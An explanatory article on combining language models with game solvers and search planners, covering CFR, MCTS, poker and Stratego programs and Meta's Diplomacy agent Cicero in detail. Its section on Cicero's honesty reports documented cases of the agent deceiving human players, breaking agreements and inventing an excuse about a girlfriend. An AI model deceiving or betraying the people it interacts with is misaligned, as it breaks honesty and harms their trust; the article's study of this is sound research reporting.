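# Combining language models with game-theoretic solvers and search planners

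## Solvers, search planners and language models in games

The strongest programs for board and card games work by calculation. A solver takes a formal description of a game and computes an exact or approximate equilibrium. A search planner chooses a move by simulating possible continuations of the game. Programs of these two kinds have beaten the best human players at chess, Go, poker and, most recently, the board wargame Stratego. Language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text. They can read a rulebook, negotiate or write a program, but they have played these games less well. A hybrid system divides the work of playing between a language model and a solver or search planner. Whether a hybrid makes sense depends on what input the solver needs and what output it produces.

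### Game trees and information sets

A game tree lays out every way a game can go. Each node is a position, each branch below it is an action open to the player whose turn it is, and each path ends in a payoff for every player. For dice and cards, theorists add a player called chance, who acts with known probabilities. Chess players can see exactly where they are in the tree, but poker players can't. An information set is the set of positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. For the first player to act in a poker hand, for example, all the deals in which that player holds the same cards belong to one information set, whatever the other players hold (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*).

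A strategy, or policy, gives the probability of each action at each information set. These probabilities must be the same for every position in the set because the player can't tell which one is real. A pure strategy always picks the same action at a given information set, while a mixed strategy picks at random with fixed probabilities. Good play in games with hidden information usually requires a mixed strategy. A poker player who bets only with strong cards reveals their strength by betting, and one who bluffs on every weak hand soon gets called, so the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs.

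### Equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' given strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each gesture with probability 1/3. An exercise in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Against this opponent, paper wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game at stakes of one unit. Rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.1. The best response is therefore to play paper every time, although an opponent could easily beat that strategy by playing scissors.

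Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. For a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, define it as

expl(σ) = ½ · { [max u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) − u₁(σ)] + [max u₂(σ₁, σ₂′) − u₂(σ)] }

Here σ is the pair of strategies (σ₁, σ₂), u₁ and u₂ are the players' expected payoffs, and each maximum is over every strategy (σ₁′ or σ₂′) that the player could switch to. Each square bracket is what one player would gain by switching to a best response, and the formula averages the two gains. If both players of rock-paper-scissors use the 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 mixture, each could gain 0.1, so the exploitability is 0.1. It is 1 if both always play rock, and zero at equilibrium. Poker researchers usually state such quantities in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two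 forced bets that open a hand.

In a fair two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, call a game fair if the rules favour neither side or if the players alternate sides. To prove the result, let v be the first player's expected payoff when both players follow the equilibrium. The second player cannot gain by deviating, by the definition of an equilibrium. Since the payoffs sum to zero, no deviation by the second player can push the first player's expected payoff below v. In a symmetric game v must be zero, because either player could break even by copying the other's strategy, so neither can have an equilibrium payoff below zero, and the two payoffs sum to zero.

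The equilibrium guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player still loses many individual hands. The strategy is also cautious. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing each move with probability 1/3 only breaks even on average, while paper would win every time. This caution is less of a drawback in poker than it might seem, because opponents make mistakes and, as Brown and Sandholm point out, equilibrium play then wins in expectation without trying to identify them. A player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a weakness can be exploited in turn. The guarantee applies only to two players with opposed interests, not to games with more players or partly shared interests.

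### Regret matching and CFR

Rock-paper-scissors can be solved by hand, but larger games require an algorithm. The standard one for games with hidden information is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). At its core is regret matching, a simpler procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000.

Two players bet a dollar each on rock-paper-scissors. One plays rock, the other plays paper, and the rock player loses a dollar. The regret for an action is the payoff it would have brought, with the opponent's move held fixed, minus the payoff the player got. For rock that is 0. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. Regret matching makes the next probabilities proportional to the positive regrets, which sum to 3, so the player next chooses rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors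 with probability 2/3.

In the next round of Neller and Lanctot's example, the same player plays scissors against rock and loses again. The regrets from this round are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Adding these to the earlier regrets gives 1, 3 and 2, so the player next chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

This method would do badly at a real table against someone who knows it, because the opponent could do the same calculations and predict which actions it will favor. It is used in self-play, where a computer runs both sides over many rounds. The strategy in any single round is erratic and may never settle, but in a two-player zero-sum game the two players' average strategies over all rounds converge to a Nash equilibrium.

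Poker doesn't fit into a table of three gestures. One could in principle list every complete plan for a hand and run regret matching over the list, but the list grows exponentially with the size of the game. Zinkevich and colleagues found a way to split the overall regret into separate pieces, one for each information set, and to run regret matching on each piece independently. On every iteration, for each information set I and each action a available there, the algorithm computes

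r(I, a) = π(I) · [u(I, a) − u(I)]

where u(I) is the player's expected payoff from I onwards under the current strategies, and u(I, a) is the same payoff if the player takes action a at I. The weight π(I) is the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to I if the player were trying to get there. Leaving out the player's own probability of getting there makes the regret "counterfactual", and it means that an information set the player currently avoids can still accumulate regret and come back into use. The algorithm adds r(I, a) to a running total, sets the next probabilities at I in proportion to the positive totals, and chooses uniformly if no total is positive.

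Two results make this work. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. They also showed that the bound on overall regret shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so four times the computation halves the guaranteed error. They combined this with a known theorem that if both players' average regret is below a small number ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε.

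Their test game was two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 9 × 10¹⁷ positions. That was too many, so they solved an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that treats similar situations as one. They sorted the possible card sequences into ten buckets on each betting round, which left about 1.65 × 10¹² positions and 57 million information sets. After two billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, the exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure applies only inside the abstract game. An opponent who distinguishes between hands that the abstraction lumps together could win more, and computing how much more was infeasible. The same gap between the solved game and the game people play reappears whenever a language model helps to write the smaller game.

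### Monte Carlo tree search

CFR in this form works out a strategy for the whole game before anyone sits down to play. A search planner waits until it has a position in front of it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of simulated continuations from that position and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, it walks down the tree built so far, taking at each node the action with the highest score.
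2. Expansion: on reaching a position with an untried action, it adds a new node for the result.
3. Simulation: from the new node it plays the game to the end with fast, often random moves. Alternatively a value function, an estimate of how well a player will do from a given position, supplies a number at once.
4. Backpropagation: it carries the result back up the path and updates the visit count and average payoff of each action along the way.

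The score in the selection step usually comes from the UCT formula, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006:

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average payoff so far of action a in position s, to the player who moves there. N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s, a) counts the times the planner tried that action, and c sets the weight given to exploration. For example, a position might have 100 visits, with one move winning 60% of its 70 simulations and another winning 50% of its 30. With c at √2, the first scores 0.60 + 0.36 = 0.96 and the second 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, so the next simulation goes to the move with the lower win rate, because it has been tried less. As visits increase, the second term shrinks and the simulations concentrate on the better moves. When time is up, the planner typically plays the move with the most visits.

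In a game with hidden information, the current state is uncertain, so the planner has no single state from which to start its search. Information Set MCTS, which Peter Cowling and colleagues described in 2012, therefore samples a complete state before each simulation, consistent with everything the player has seen. In poker, this means giving the opponent a hand from the cards not in view. The planner then runs the four steps of MCTS as though the sampled state were the true one. Each node in the tree represents an information set, so the search combines results from different samples, and the planner must choose the same action against strong and weak hands that it can't tell apart. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary MCTS for games without hidden information and Information Set MCTS for games with it.

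A hidden state can be consistent with the observed play but unlikely. A poker opponent who has raised three times could hold the worst possible hand, but probably doesn't, and a sampler that ignores these probabilities will skew the search results. Lehrach and colleagues check that the hidden states they sample are possible, and acknowledge that this doesn't give each state its correct probability.

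Better sampling would not solve a deeper problem, which Brown and Sandholm illustrate with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly and the second then responds. If the first player searches one move ahead and assumes that the second plays the equilibrium mixture, all three moves have an expected value of zero, so the search could choose rock every time. But an opponent who noticed could switch to paper, and rock would then be worth −1. Unlike in chess, where a position has a fixed value under best play, the value of what follows a move here depends on how often the player makes that move. A search that treats this value as fixed can produce a strategy that is easy to exploit. Information Set MCTS has the same problem and no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. The leading poker programs also search, but they use methods designed to deal with it.

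### What specialist programs achieve without a language model

Libratus was the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report that it played 120,000 hands against four specialists in the game over 20 days in January 2017 and won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands.

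The game has around 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so even a single pass through the tree is impossible. Libratus starts from a "blueprint", a strategy computed with a variant of CFR for a simplified version of the game that has fewer bet sizes and groups similar hands together. For the last betting round, this grouping reduces 2.4 billion possible card combinations to 1.25 million buckets. When play reaches the third round, or any earlier point where the rest of the game is small enough, Libratus builds a more detailed model of what remains and solves it during play. To avoid the problem shown in the rock-paper-scissors example, the calculation lets the opponent choose, for each possible hand, between playing on against the new strategy and taking a payoff equal to what that hand was worth under the blueprint. The new strategy therefore has to hold up against all of the opponent's possible hands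 at once. On the nights between sessions, a third component computed responses to bet sizes that the humans had favoured and the blueprint lacked.

Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, show how much solving during play contributed. The blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. The full system won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

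Pluribus, from the same two researchers, plays six-player poker. Equilibrium no longer guarantees anything with that many players, so they aimed for consistent wins over elite humans instead. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, it searches a limited distance ahead. To allow for opponents who change strategy beyond that point, it lets each player choose among four continuations: the blueprint, or the blueprint biased towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (4.8 bb/100) over 10,000 hands in 12 days against five professionals at a time, Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reported. Facebook AI, which developed the program jointly with Carnegie Mellon University, put that at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. In a separate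 experiment, according to Carnegie Mellon University, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each lost to five copies of the program over 5,000 hands.

AI took much longer to master Stratego than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece in battle. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a hold'em player. The methods behind Libratus and Pluribus keep track of the hands a player might hold, and the computation they need grows with that number. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, quotes Gabriele Farina, the senior author of the Stratego work, as saying that such techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting".

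*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the program that succeeded. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. A pair of neural networks learns to arrange and move the pieces through 163 million games of self-play. Over training, the learning steps shrink together with a term that keeps play random, which damps the cycling that hidden information tends to cause. Another network learns from those games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out candidate moves up to 40 turns ahead, and uses the resulting estimates to make one more learning step for that position alone. It then draws its move at random from the improved policy. Ataraxos uses neither CFR nor MCTS. It takes about 1.26 seconds per move on average.

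Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Twenty games is a small sample for a game with so much chance, and the games were not independent, so significance tests mean less than usual. However, the format favoured Niemeijer, who knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for a weakness. Nobody can compute exploitability in the full game of Stratego or no-limit hold'em, so a strong player's unsuccessful search for weaknesses is a rough substitute. After the match, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

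Training the Stratego system cost a few thousand dollars, and its reinforcement learning used about 1/500 of the compute of DeepMind's earlier DeepNash, which never reached the level of the top humans. Versions of the same design beat champions at a smaller Stratego variant and set records at the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game that also has hidden information. The network trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Achieving superhuman play at a given game is now cheap if a computer can run the game millions of times.

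### What they lack and what a language model can supply

That condition is demanding. Someone has to formally specify the possible positions, the legal actions in each, what each player sees, how chance behaves, when the game ends and what each outcome is worth. For Ataraxos, the team wrote a Stratego simulator that was designed for about ten million board updates per second and includes the tournament rules against endless chasing. Sokota and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Nobody has such a simulator for a salary negotiation or a takeover bid, where there is no list of legal actions and the payoffs depend on people's private preferences.

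These programs also don't converse with other players. Poker and Stratego hardly require it, but in many strategic situations participants act mostly by making offers, threats and promises and by asking questions. The board game Diplomacy is a well-known example, and Meta's program Cicero played it in 2022 by combining a language model with a planner.

Language models are at their best with the parts of a game that involve language, such as conducting a conversation or turning a rulebook into code. Lehrach and colleagues had a model write functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, what each player observes and the final payoffs, and then ran MCTS on the resulting code. Li and Huang had a model read a description of a game and name the features that make two hands strategically alike. Ordinary clustering then used those features to build an abstraction, which CFR solved. Li and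 Huang divided the work this way because they consider language models good at describing strategic structure in words but unreliable at computing an equilibrium.

A solver's guarantee covers only the game it receives. If the language model gets a rule wrong, or misjudges how much the other side values a quick deal, the solver will return a sound strategy for the wrong game. A language model that plays directly has no formal description to get wrong, but it also has no guaranteed limit on how much it can lose to an opponent.

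Researchers have proposed three ways for general AI to reach superhuman strategic play. In the first, a solver or search planner chooses the moves, and the language model only translates and talks. In the second, the language model builds what the solver needs, such as code for the game's rules, the abstraction, or parts of the solving algorithm. In the third, the language model is trained until it plans well enough alone, and solvers are used only to help train it, if at all.

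## The case for a solver that decides and a language model that negotiates

Cicero, built at Meta, was the first AI agent to play the board game Diplomacy at human level. Diplomacy players win largely by persuading others to help them. In Cicero, a planner chose every move and a language model wrote the messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) describes the system, whose language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Cicero's engineering is dated, but it is still the best-documented case of a solver choosing the moves in a game where the players talk.

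### Diplomacy and its rules

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War, each running a power such as France or Turkey. Each player starts with three or four units, which are armies and fleets, on a map of 75 regions. A player who holds 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. On each turn the players first negotiate in private, two at a time, and then reveal their written orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. If two equally supported units try to enter the same region, normally neither gets in, so a player can seldom advance without help. Players are free to break their promises. Most games end without an outright winner, and in Meta's experiments the players then shared the points in proportion to the squares of their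 supply centre counts. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would get 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

Researchers often use a version called "no-press" Diplomacy, which has the same rules but no messages, so players can signal to each other only through their moves.

### Why self-play fails among people

Self-play had already produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, so Meta's researchers tried it on Diplomacy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, too many to list, so DORA uses one neural network to generate a short list of candidates for each player and another, a value function, to evaluate the positions that follow one turn later. Regret matching then finds an approximate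 equilibrium among the candidates.

This worked in a two-player version, France against Austria, where DORA took 78% of the points in 26 games against top players, after a statistical correction for luck. It was still far from an exact equilibrium, since an opponent the team trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time. The seven-player results were strange. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%, which is less than an equal share, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. The team then trained DORA again from a different random starting point. When one copy from each run played with six from the other, the single copies scored 7.5% and 3.2%.

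DORA had learned to play well with itself, but it played badly with everyone else. A support order works only if it names exactly the move the other unit makes. Suppose France and Germany would both gain if one of them took Belgium with the other's support. Either country could attack, and each arrangement is stable if both expect it, but if both give support and neither attacks, they waste the turn. Players need a shared convention, and self-play settles on one of many at random. Which one it settles on doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, because equilibrium play is safe against any opponent. Equilibrium play has no such guarantee in a game with seven players who need allies, even with more computation.

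The pattern held in a later tournament with human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. DORA's average score was 13%, which ranked 32nd among the 43 players with at least five games. A version of the paper's new program, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and came first. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but the gap between it and DORA is unlikely to be due to chance.

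Starting self-play from human games was not enough, and training also had to keep the program's play close to human play throughout. The team trained a version of DORA that first imitated human games and then improved through self-play without that constraint. Its play drifted away from human play during training, and it scored 15% in a mixed population of programs where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

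### Planning close to human play

The method that does this in Diplodocus, and later in Cicero, is called piKL. It starts from a network that imitates people by predicting the orders they gave in recorded games. If τ(a) is the probability that this network gives to action a, piKL assumes that each player wants a high expected payoff u but pays a penalty for straying from τ:

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

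Here π is the player's policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. With the other players' policies fixed, the policy that maximises U has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

The probability of a move a is proportional to how likely a human would be to make it, multiplied by a factor that grows with the move's expected value, Q(a).

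Suppose the imitation network gives a cautious move probability 0.9 and a bold one 0.1, while their values are 0.5 and 0.7. With λ at 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e⁵ ≈ 134 and 0.1 × e⁷ ≈ 110, so the predicted probabilities are about 55% and 45%. With λ at 0.05, the exponents double and the bold move becomes more likely, at about 86% to 14%. Raising a move's value by λ multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. A very large λ gives pure imitation, and a λ near zero gives a player who only maximises value.

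The value of a move depends on what everyone else does, so piKL has to repeat the calculation, much as regret matching does. In each round it applies the formula to every player, using the other players' average policies so far, and mixes the result into the running average. For two-player zero-sum games, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that the version in Diplodocus converges to an equilibrium of the modified game, where the penalty applies to both players. In Diplomacy, piKL serves mainly to predict how people will play.

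Some people follow convention more closely than others. Diplodocus and Cicero allow for this by drawing λ at random from a range in each round, and they use a low λ when they choose their own move. They therefore predict fairly human behaviour from others but put more weight on expected value in their own play. The penalty also applies during self-play training, so the resulting value function estimates what a position is worth if the game continues between strong players with human habits.

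### One turn of Cicero

Adding conversation to this planner meant that it had to take account of what people said, and that the language model had to write messages that helped the plan. The team linked the two with what it calls an intent, a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to.

In one position from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero has just suggested that they stop fighting. After England replies, Cicero begins to plan.

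Cicero first predicts what every player will do. A network trained on human games takes the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations as input, and outputs the imitation probabilities τ. Cicero keeps 35 candidate sets of orders for each player. Some come from this network and others from a policy trained by self-play, which can suggest good moves that people tend to overlook.

Cicero next runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, because conversations are private. If Cicero and Italy agree to attack Austria, Austria doesn't know it, so a forecast of Austria's orders that used that conversation would be wrong. Each run has 256 rounds, in which the other five players follow the self-play policy. Cicero then combines the six forecasts, giving more weight to sets of orders that tend to occur together, because the other players have also been talking among themselves.

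Cicero then chooses its own orders. It picks the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a)

with λ at 0.003. The second term is a small bonus for doing what a human in its place, with the same conversations behind them, would probably do.

In the example, Cicero's moves depend on England's reply. If England agrees to withdraw, Cicero puts the chance of a retreat at 85%, pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and attacks Edinburgh. If England accepts on condition that France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because the planner calculates that moving them would leave France too exposed.

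The intent for the next message combines those orders with an action for the recipient. Cicero picks the action that is best for itself among those that the recipient is reasonably likely to play and that a human might plausibly bring up in the conversation. When Cicero requests help, it therefore tends to ask for something the other player might really do.

The language model then writes a message to fit the intent. The team trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the site webDiplomacy, and labelled each message with an intent. To produce the labels, they trained a separate network to infer which orders a message implied. Using the orders that the sender went on to give would have taught the model to lie, because a friendly message from a player who promised support and then attacked would have been labelled with a hostile plan. The team also left out the 5% of turns in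 which players seemed most likely to have lied, and after each message they inserted a fictitious exchange in which both sides confirmed that they had entered their orders. On a small test set, the inferred orders matched the content of the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

Several filters check each candidate message. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, such as contradictions or references to moves that never happened. Another filter rejects messages that would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely. A third estimates how the recipient would respond. When eight candidates differ enough in their expected effect on Cicero's score, this filter discards the worst three, which mostly prevents Cicero from telling a player that it plans to attack them. In the league games, the nonsense classifiers rejected 53% of candidates and the check against the plan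 rejected 19%, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and when time runs out it plays the latest one.

The strongest reason for letting the planner decide comes from a test of the imitation network alone. In one position, the network gave a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then sent England a message thanking it for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The network then gave an 85% probability to the move to Belgium. In human games, people send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned to associate the thanks with the move, and anyone who noticed could manipulate its forecasts. The planner also evaluates whether the move is good for England, which removes the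 weakness.

### The league result

Cicero played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the others, which put it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second to a player who averaged 35% over 11 games. These results show that Cicero was a strong player by human standards, but not that it was superhuman.

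The league used five-minute negotiation periods, and games stopped after eight game years. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they expected slower formats, with longer and more detailed negotiation, to be harder for it. Cicero occasionally contradicted itself or its plan. It also considered only how a message would affect the current turn, so it could not choose a message to build a relationship or get information for later turns.

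The design depends heavily on features of Diplomacy, and few real negotiations have any of them. The team had records of 125,261 human games and an exact simulator. A plan in Diplomacy is also a list of orders in a fixed notation, so the planner and the language model can exchange it without losing information.

### Which part won the games

To measure what each part contributes, the team played each variant of Cicero against six copies of another agent, in 280 simulated games per pairing. The other agent was either Cicero itself or an "imitation agent", which talks and moves by copying human players and has no planner. An equal share is again 14.3%, and the standard errors are below two percentage points.

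| Variant | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Full Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it gets | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value function learned from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
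| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Planning clearly matters. An imitation agent among six Ciceros scores 4.5%, and replacing the value function learned from self-play with one learned from human games lowers the score by about six points against either opponent. The results for dialogue are harder to interpret. Sending no messages leads to very poor results against imitation agents, yet removing the intents and filters, which are meant to improve the messages, does no harm and may even help.

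Brown and colleagues warn against taking these dialogue results at face value. In the human games, people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the imitation agents had learned to be friendly to anyone who writes a lot, with little regard for content. Without filters, more messages get through and the score goes up. Against other Ciceros, sending four times as many messages gained only about one point, which is within the margin of error.

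Better evidence for the intents comes from two expert players, who rated messages in 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. Both belonged to the team and had picked the positions themselves. They judged 93% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the model had the intent, and 83% when it had only the board and the conversation. They rated 37% of messages written with the intent as notably better than an average human's, compared with 29% of those written without it. The intents therefore improved the messages, though the ratings don't measure whether better messages won more points.

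In the league games, conversation changed Cicero's play, but human players seem to have gotten more out of it. The team compared the orders Cicero planned before any conversation on each turn with those it finally gave. Talking raised the number of coordinated supports, in which one player backs a move that another actually makes, from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

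Two years later a separate team, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), tested strategy and communication separately in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats, three of which could communicate. These three used ordinary language in 60 games and could send only messages about concrete moves in another 60. In the last 60, the program sent random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the better of the two meaningful conditions added 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8. Meta's own tests had found that messages barely influence Cicero, so this result may reflect weakness in how it responds to messages as much as in how it writes them.

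The team then organised 24 games with people. Humans played two to four seats in each game, 69 in all, and Cicero played the rest. Negotiation lasted ten minutes per turn, and everybody knew that programs were playing. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Because it held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. The comparison by country is more telling. Cicero averaged more supply centres than humans did in all seven roles, from a near tie as Italy (4.1 against 3.9) to a wide lead as Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

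Before each negotiation, the humans entered the orders they had in mind, and Cicero's plan was already recorded. The team could therefore count a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it beforehand. Both humans and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. Humans' suggestions persuaded other humans 21.1% of the time, while Cicero's persuaded humans 10.9% of the time. The program that detected these cases found 72% of them, and 81% of the cases it flagged were real.

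Cicero won while persuading people about half as often as they persuaded each other, most likely because its planner made better use of whatever cooperation it got. Suspicion may explain part of the persuasion gap, since the players knew about the programs and became good at spotting them. By the end of a game, their identifications reached an F-score of 0.81, where 1 means no mistakes. Nobody in the 2022 league had been looking for programs. The missing experiment would restrict Cicero's language and have it play against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed one but had not yet run it.

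None of this shows that a planner must keep making the decisions. The alternative in Meta's tests was a small model that only imitated highly rated human players. Later language models such as DipLLM learned to choose good Diplomacy moves themselves, and others have played the full game without a planner, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with these models.

### Was Cicero honest?

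Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", in a game where lying is routine. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab". The claim rests on Cicero's intents, because its messages start from the orders it plans to give at that moment, even when a lie would serve it better.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the game records and disagreed. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which leaves aside whether a program has intentions. Four of their cases stand out:

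- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- In the same game it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
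- After a technical failure had kept it out of a game for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero can break a promise that was sincere when it was made. For example, it sends England a message that matches its current plan, but then Germany makes an offer, and the planner runs again and ranks a different set of orders highest. The promise to England now affects the decision only through the small bonus for human-like play. If the imitation network, given the promise, predicts that keeping it is nine times as likely as breaking it, the bonus for keeping it is 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.7 percentage points of the final score. At a hundred times as likely, it is 1.4 points. Cicero will go ahead with any betrayal that the planner estimates will gain more than the bonus, and it doesn't have to tell England.

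Promises about later turns are even weaker. The planner works out orders only for the current turn, and the imitation network fills in the later part of each intent. When Cicero offers a lasting peace, the message imitates what a human would probably say at that point and isn't based on a plan. This lack of planning could explain the attack on Russia, and replanning could explain the broken agreement on the troop-free zone.

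The North Sea case is different because Cicero made its plan with Germany first. Park and colleagues conclude that it can't simply have changed its plan later. Separate machines handled the conversations with different players to keep up with the pace of the league, so a message could slightly lag behind what Cicero had just agreed with someone else. That might explain an inconsistency lasting a few seconds, but it hardly explains why Cicero reassured England and then reported back to Germany.

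The training data is a more plausible explanation. Park and colleagues mention that the team trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the games, but only the network that inferred intents used that subset. The model that wrote the messages learned from the full collection, including the lies. People who plan an attack rarely tell the victim, so the data contained few honest messages that went with hostile plans, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that such plans took the model beyond what its training covered well. A conditional promise to defend someone also isn't an order for the current turn, which makes it hard to check against the plan. The value filter also discarded the messages that would most damage Cicero's prospects, which would have included an honest warning to England. This account fits the design, though nobody has traced the messages through the system to confirm it.

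The excuse about a girlfriend was the sort that people give in online games, and it had nothing to do with any plan. The language model produced it even though the team had blocked about a hundred words and phrases to prevent invented personal details.

Park and colleagues chose striking examples of deception and did not estimate how common they were. Wongkamjan and colleagues did, using a program to compare the moves that players promised with the orders they gave. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, and humans did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. However, only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it could not detect a false offer of alliance, the kind of deception that Park and colleagues found most serious. The human players thought Cicero lied more than people did, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies and 7.1% of those from other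 humans. But they were poor judges, and correctly identified only five lies in the messages between humans. They also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of their messages to each other.

Cicero can fairly be called "largely honest" by the standards of Diplomacy players, but "never intentionally backstab" is wrong in any sense that would matter to the person playing Russia. Little in the planner's calculation favored keeping promises, because its value function took only the board as input. A betrayed ally's anger could affect that calculation only later, when the ally complained in a message or retaliated.

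## The case for giving a language model a solver to call

In Cicero, the planner ran on every turn and the language model put its plans into words. A language model can instead play the game itself and call a solver when it needs one. The argument for this is that a good player doesn't need to be able to compute an equilibrium if it knows when to look one up. Language models already use calculators, search engines and code interpreters this way. To use a solver well, a model has to recognise when it is in a game the solver covers, describe the game correctly and act on the answer.

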